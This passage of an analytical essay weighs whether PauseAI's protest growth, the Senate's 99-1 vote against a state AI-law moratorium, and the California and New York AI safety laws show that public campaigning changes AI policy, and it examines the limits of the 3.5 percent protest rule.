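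The November march does not refute the claim, but it is a poor test of it because support for the campaign had surged in September. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up that month, within days of news about AI agents hacking companies and a warning that AI had a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction by the end of the decade. Miller told Foot that growth had been steady for three years "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed". This fits a jump after an alarming event better than a smooth curve. If at least 20,000 people signed up and 1,000 marched, no more than one in twenty of the new supporters attended, which is close to the Dutch turnout against cruise missiles.

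Miller also describes a march of a million people in Westminster that would oblige the prime minister to open negotiations for a global pause. A crowd of 300 has to double 11.7 times to reach a million. If it doubles every seven months, that takes almost seven years, until around the end of 2032. Many of the marchers expect superintelligence well before then. A crowd that started at 1,000 and doubled every five months would reach a million in early 2031, and one that started at 500 and doubled every twelve months would reach it in late 2037.

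Miller does not expect steady growth alone to be enough. In this scenario, a serious but survivable AI disaster suddenly makes millions of people see the danger. The reader who questioned the growth figures multiplied three rough guesses: a 50 percent chance that the doubling continues, a 10 percent chance of a big enough disaster and a 10 percent chance that the government then acts. The result was 0.5 percent. Miller replied that a disaster would itself make the government much more likely to act, and put the chance of a disaster at about 30 percent. With that figure, a 50 percent chance of government action and the same chance of continued doubling, the result would be 7.5 percent. The two mostly disagree about how likely a disaster is and whether the government would respond, and turnout at marches cannot settle either question.

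Some people in AI safety doubt that small marches matter if a later disaster is the main cause of policy change. They recall that protests against American internet piracy bills and a railway station in Stuttgart grew large quickly, after heavy press coverage and without years of tiny demonstrations. Others reply that such protests drew on older networks of activists, as Germany's anti-nuclear protests did after Fukushima. Both could be right, since small marches may do little to spread concern but still train the people who will organise a large one.

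Miller's own theory of PauseAI's growth makes the group's influence harder to prove. Miller expects AI progress to be "the primary driver of our growth", with PauseAI organising people whom the technology has already alarmed. Such progress would presumably alarm ministers too, so a government that acted might be responding to it rather than to PauseAI.

### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The provision had attracted so little attention that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, later said she had not known it was there. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

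Opposition to the provision was less overwhelming than the margin of the vote suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, the provision's leading supporter, had agreed on a five-year compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. When Blackburn abandoned the deal, the provision no longer had enough votes, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The 47 senators on the Democratic side had needed only four Republicans to join them. Public pressure therefore had to influence only a handful of senators, and the other votes are weak evidence of how strong that pressure was.

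Several groups were pressing those few Republicans. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors had opposed the provision. Whatever their views on AI, these officials wanted to protect their states' power to make laws. Child-safety groups feared that the provision would block rules on chatbots and social media, and Tennessee's musicians wanted to keep a state law against AI imitations of their voices. Steve Bannon campaigned against it among Trump's supporters.

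PauseAI opposed the provision too, but Leicht says its contribution "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's. Leicht is not a neutral judge of such groups, but the claim is believable given who else opposed the provision. The vote is fair evidence that unpopular AI policies can lose in Congress when an influential politician takes up the issue, but weak evidence that campaigns based on fear of extinction, or street protests about it, can succeed there.

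The episode also shows why it matters who has the power to decide. In Europe, individual governments could ban modified crops before the EU as a whole was ready to, and companies facing a patchwork of bans then came to support common rules. American states could play a similar part for AI only if Congress lets them. The Senate vote kept that possibility open, but in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

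### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American state law aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. Polls had shown majority support for the vetoed bill too, so public opinion alone cannot explain why Newsom signed only one of them.

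The experts involved and the bill's content changed more. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, to recommend a policy. In June 2025 the group proposed more openness, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener rewrote the new bill to match. The new bill left out the earlier one's compulsory audits and its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. Anthropic then endorsed it, which made it harder for other companies to say that nobody could comply.

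Organised supporters still contributed. Encode, the youth group that Leicht admires, co-sponsored both bills, and the fight over the first had made the subject well known in Sacramento. The veto may also have helped, since Newsom had promised to work on the problem and would have found a second veto harder to defend. But the campaigns for the bills were small and professional, with allies in the legislature, and street protest seems to have had little effect on the result.

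New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. Both houses of the legislature passed it by large majorities in June 2025. Technology companies and investors then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, while more than 150 parents wrote to ask her to sign it unchanged. She signed it in December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The agreement dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It kept a requirement to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

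In both states, public concern probably made it awkward for a governor to do nothing, experts supplied the measures, and companies helped remove the most costly ones. This is an inference from the order of events, and the governors' private reasons may have been different. It is consistent with the surviving rules, which mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing and would not pause anything. Voters had a more direct effect in the local ballots on data centers, because those votes decided the matter.

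### What the 3.5 percent rule says

Campaigners often say that a movement cannot fail once 3.5 percent of the population takes part. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied hundreds of campaigns since 1900 to overthrow a government or win a territory's independence. About half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak.

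In Britain, 3.5 percent would be about 2.4 million people. The November march, at the highest estimate, drew about one person in 69,000.

Chenoweth has since warned against treating the 3.5 percent figure as a law. At least two campaigns that exceeded it failed, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain in the 2010s. Very few campaigns reach 3.5 percent, and those that do may be large because the government is already so unpopular that a smaller campaign would have brought it down. The rule describes past cases and cannot show that more protesters would have changed the outcome of any of them.

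It also concerns a different goal, which is to bring down a government rather than change its policy. A ruler needs soldiers, police and civil servants to obey, and when millions of people protest, some of the protesters are those officials' relatives and neighbours. If enough officials refuse orders, the government falls. An elected government that declines to regulate AI does not face that danger. It can wait for the protests to end, and it loses office only if people change their votes. Even a government that agreed to regulate AI could not stop companies in other countries.

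On 15 February 2003, between 750,000 and two million people marched in London against a war in Iraq, a march of the size that Miller imagines. British troops joined the invasion five weeks later. The opponents of genetically modified crops, by contrast, won without any known march of even tens of thousands. Supermarkets could meet their demands at little cost, and governments had the votes to block approvals.

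Miller's other plan relies less on numbers. PauseAI UK would have 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about 0.015 percent of the population, with 20 in each constituency ready to visit their member of parliament together. The plan resembles the tactics of the American sugar lobby, which once had people in a single politician's district telephoning for five weeks. In early 2026 Miller thought that perhaps 100 volunteers, a hundredth of the target, would fairly reliably take part when asked. If that number doubled every seven months, the group would reach 10,000 in early 2030.
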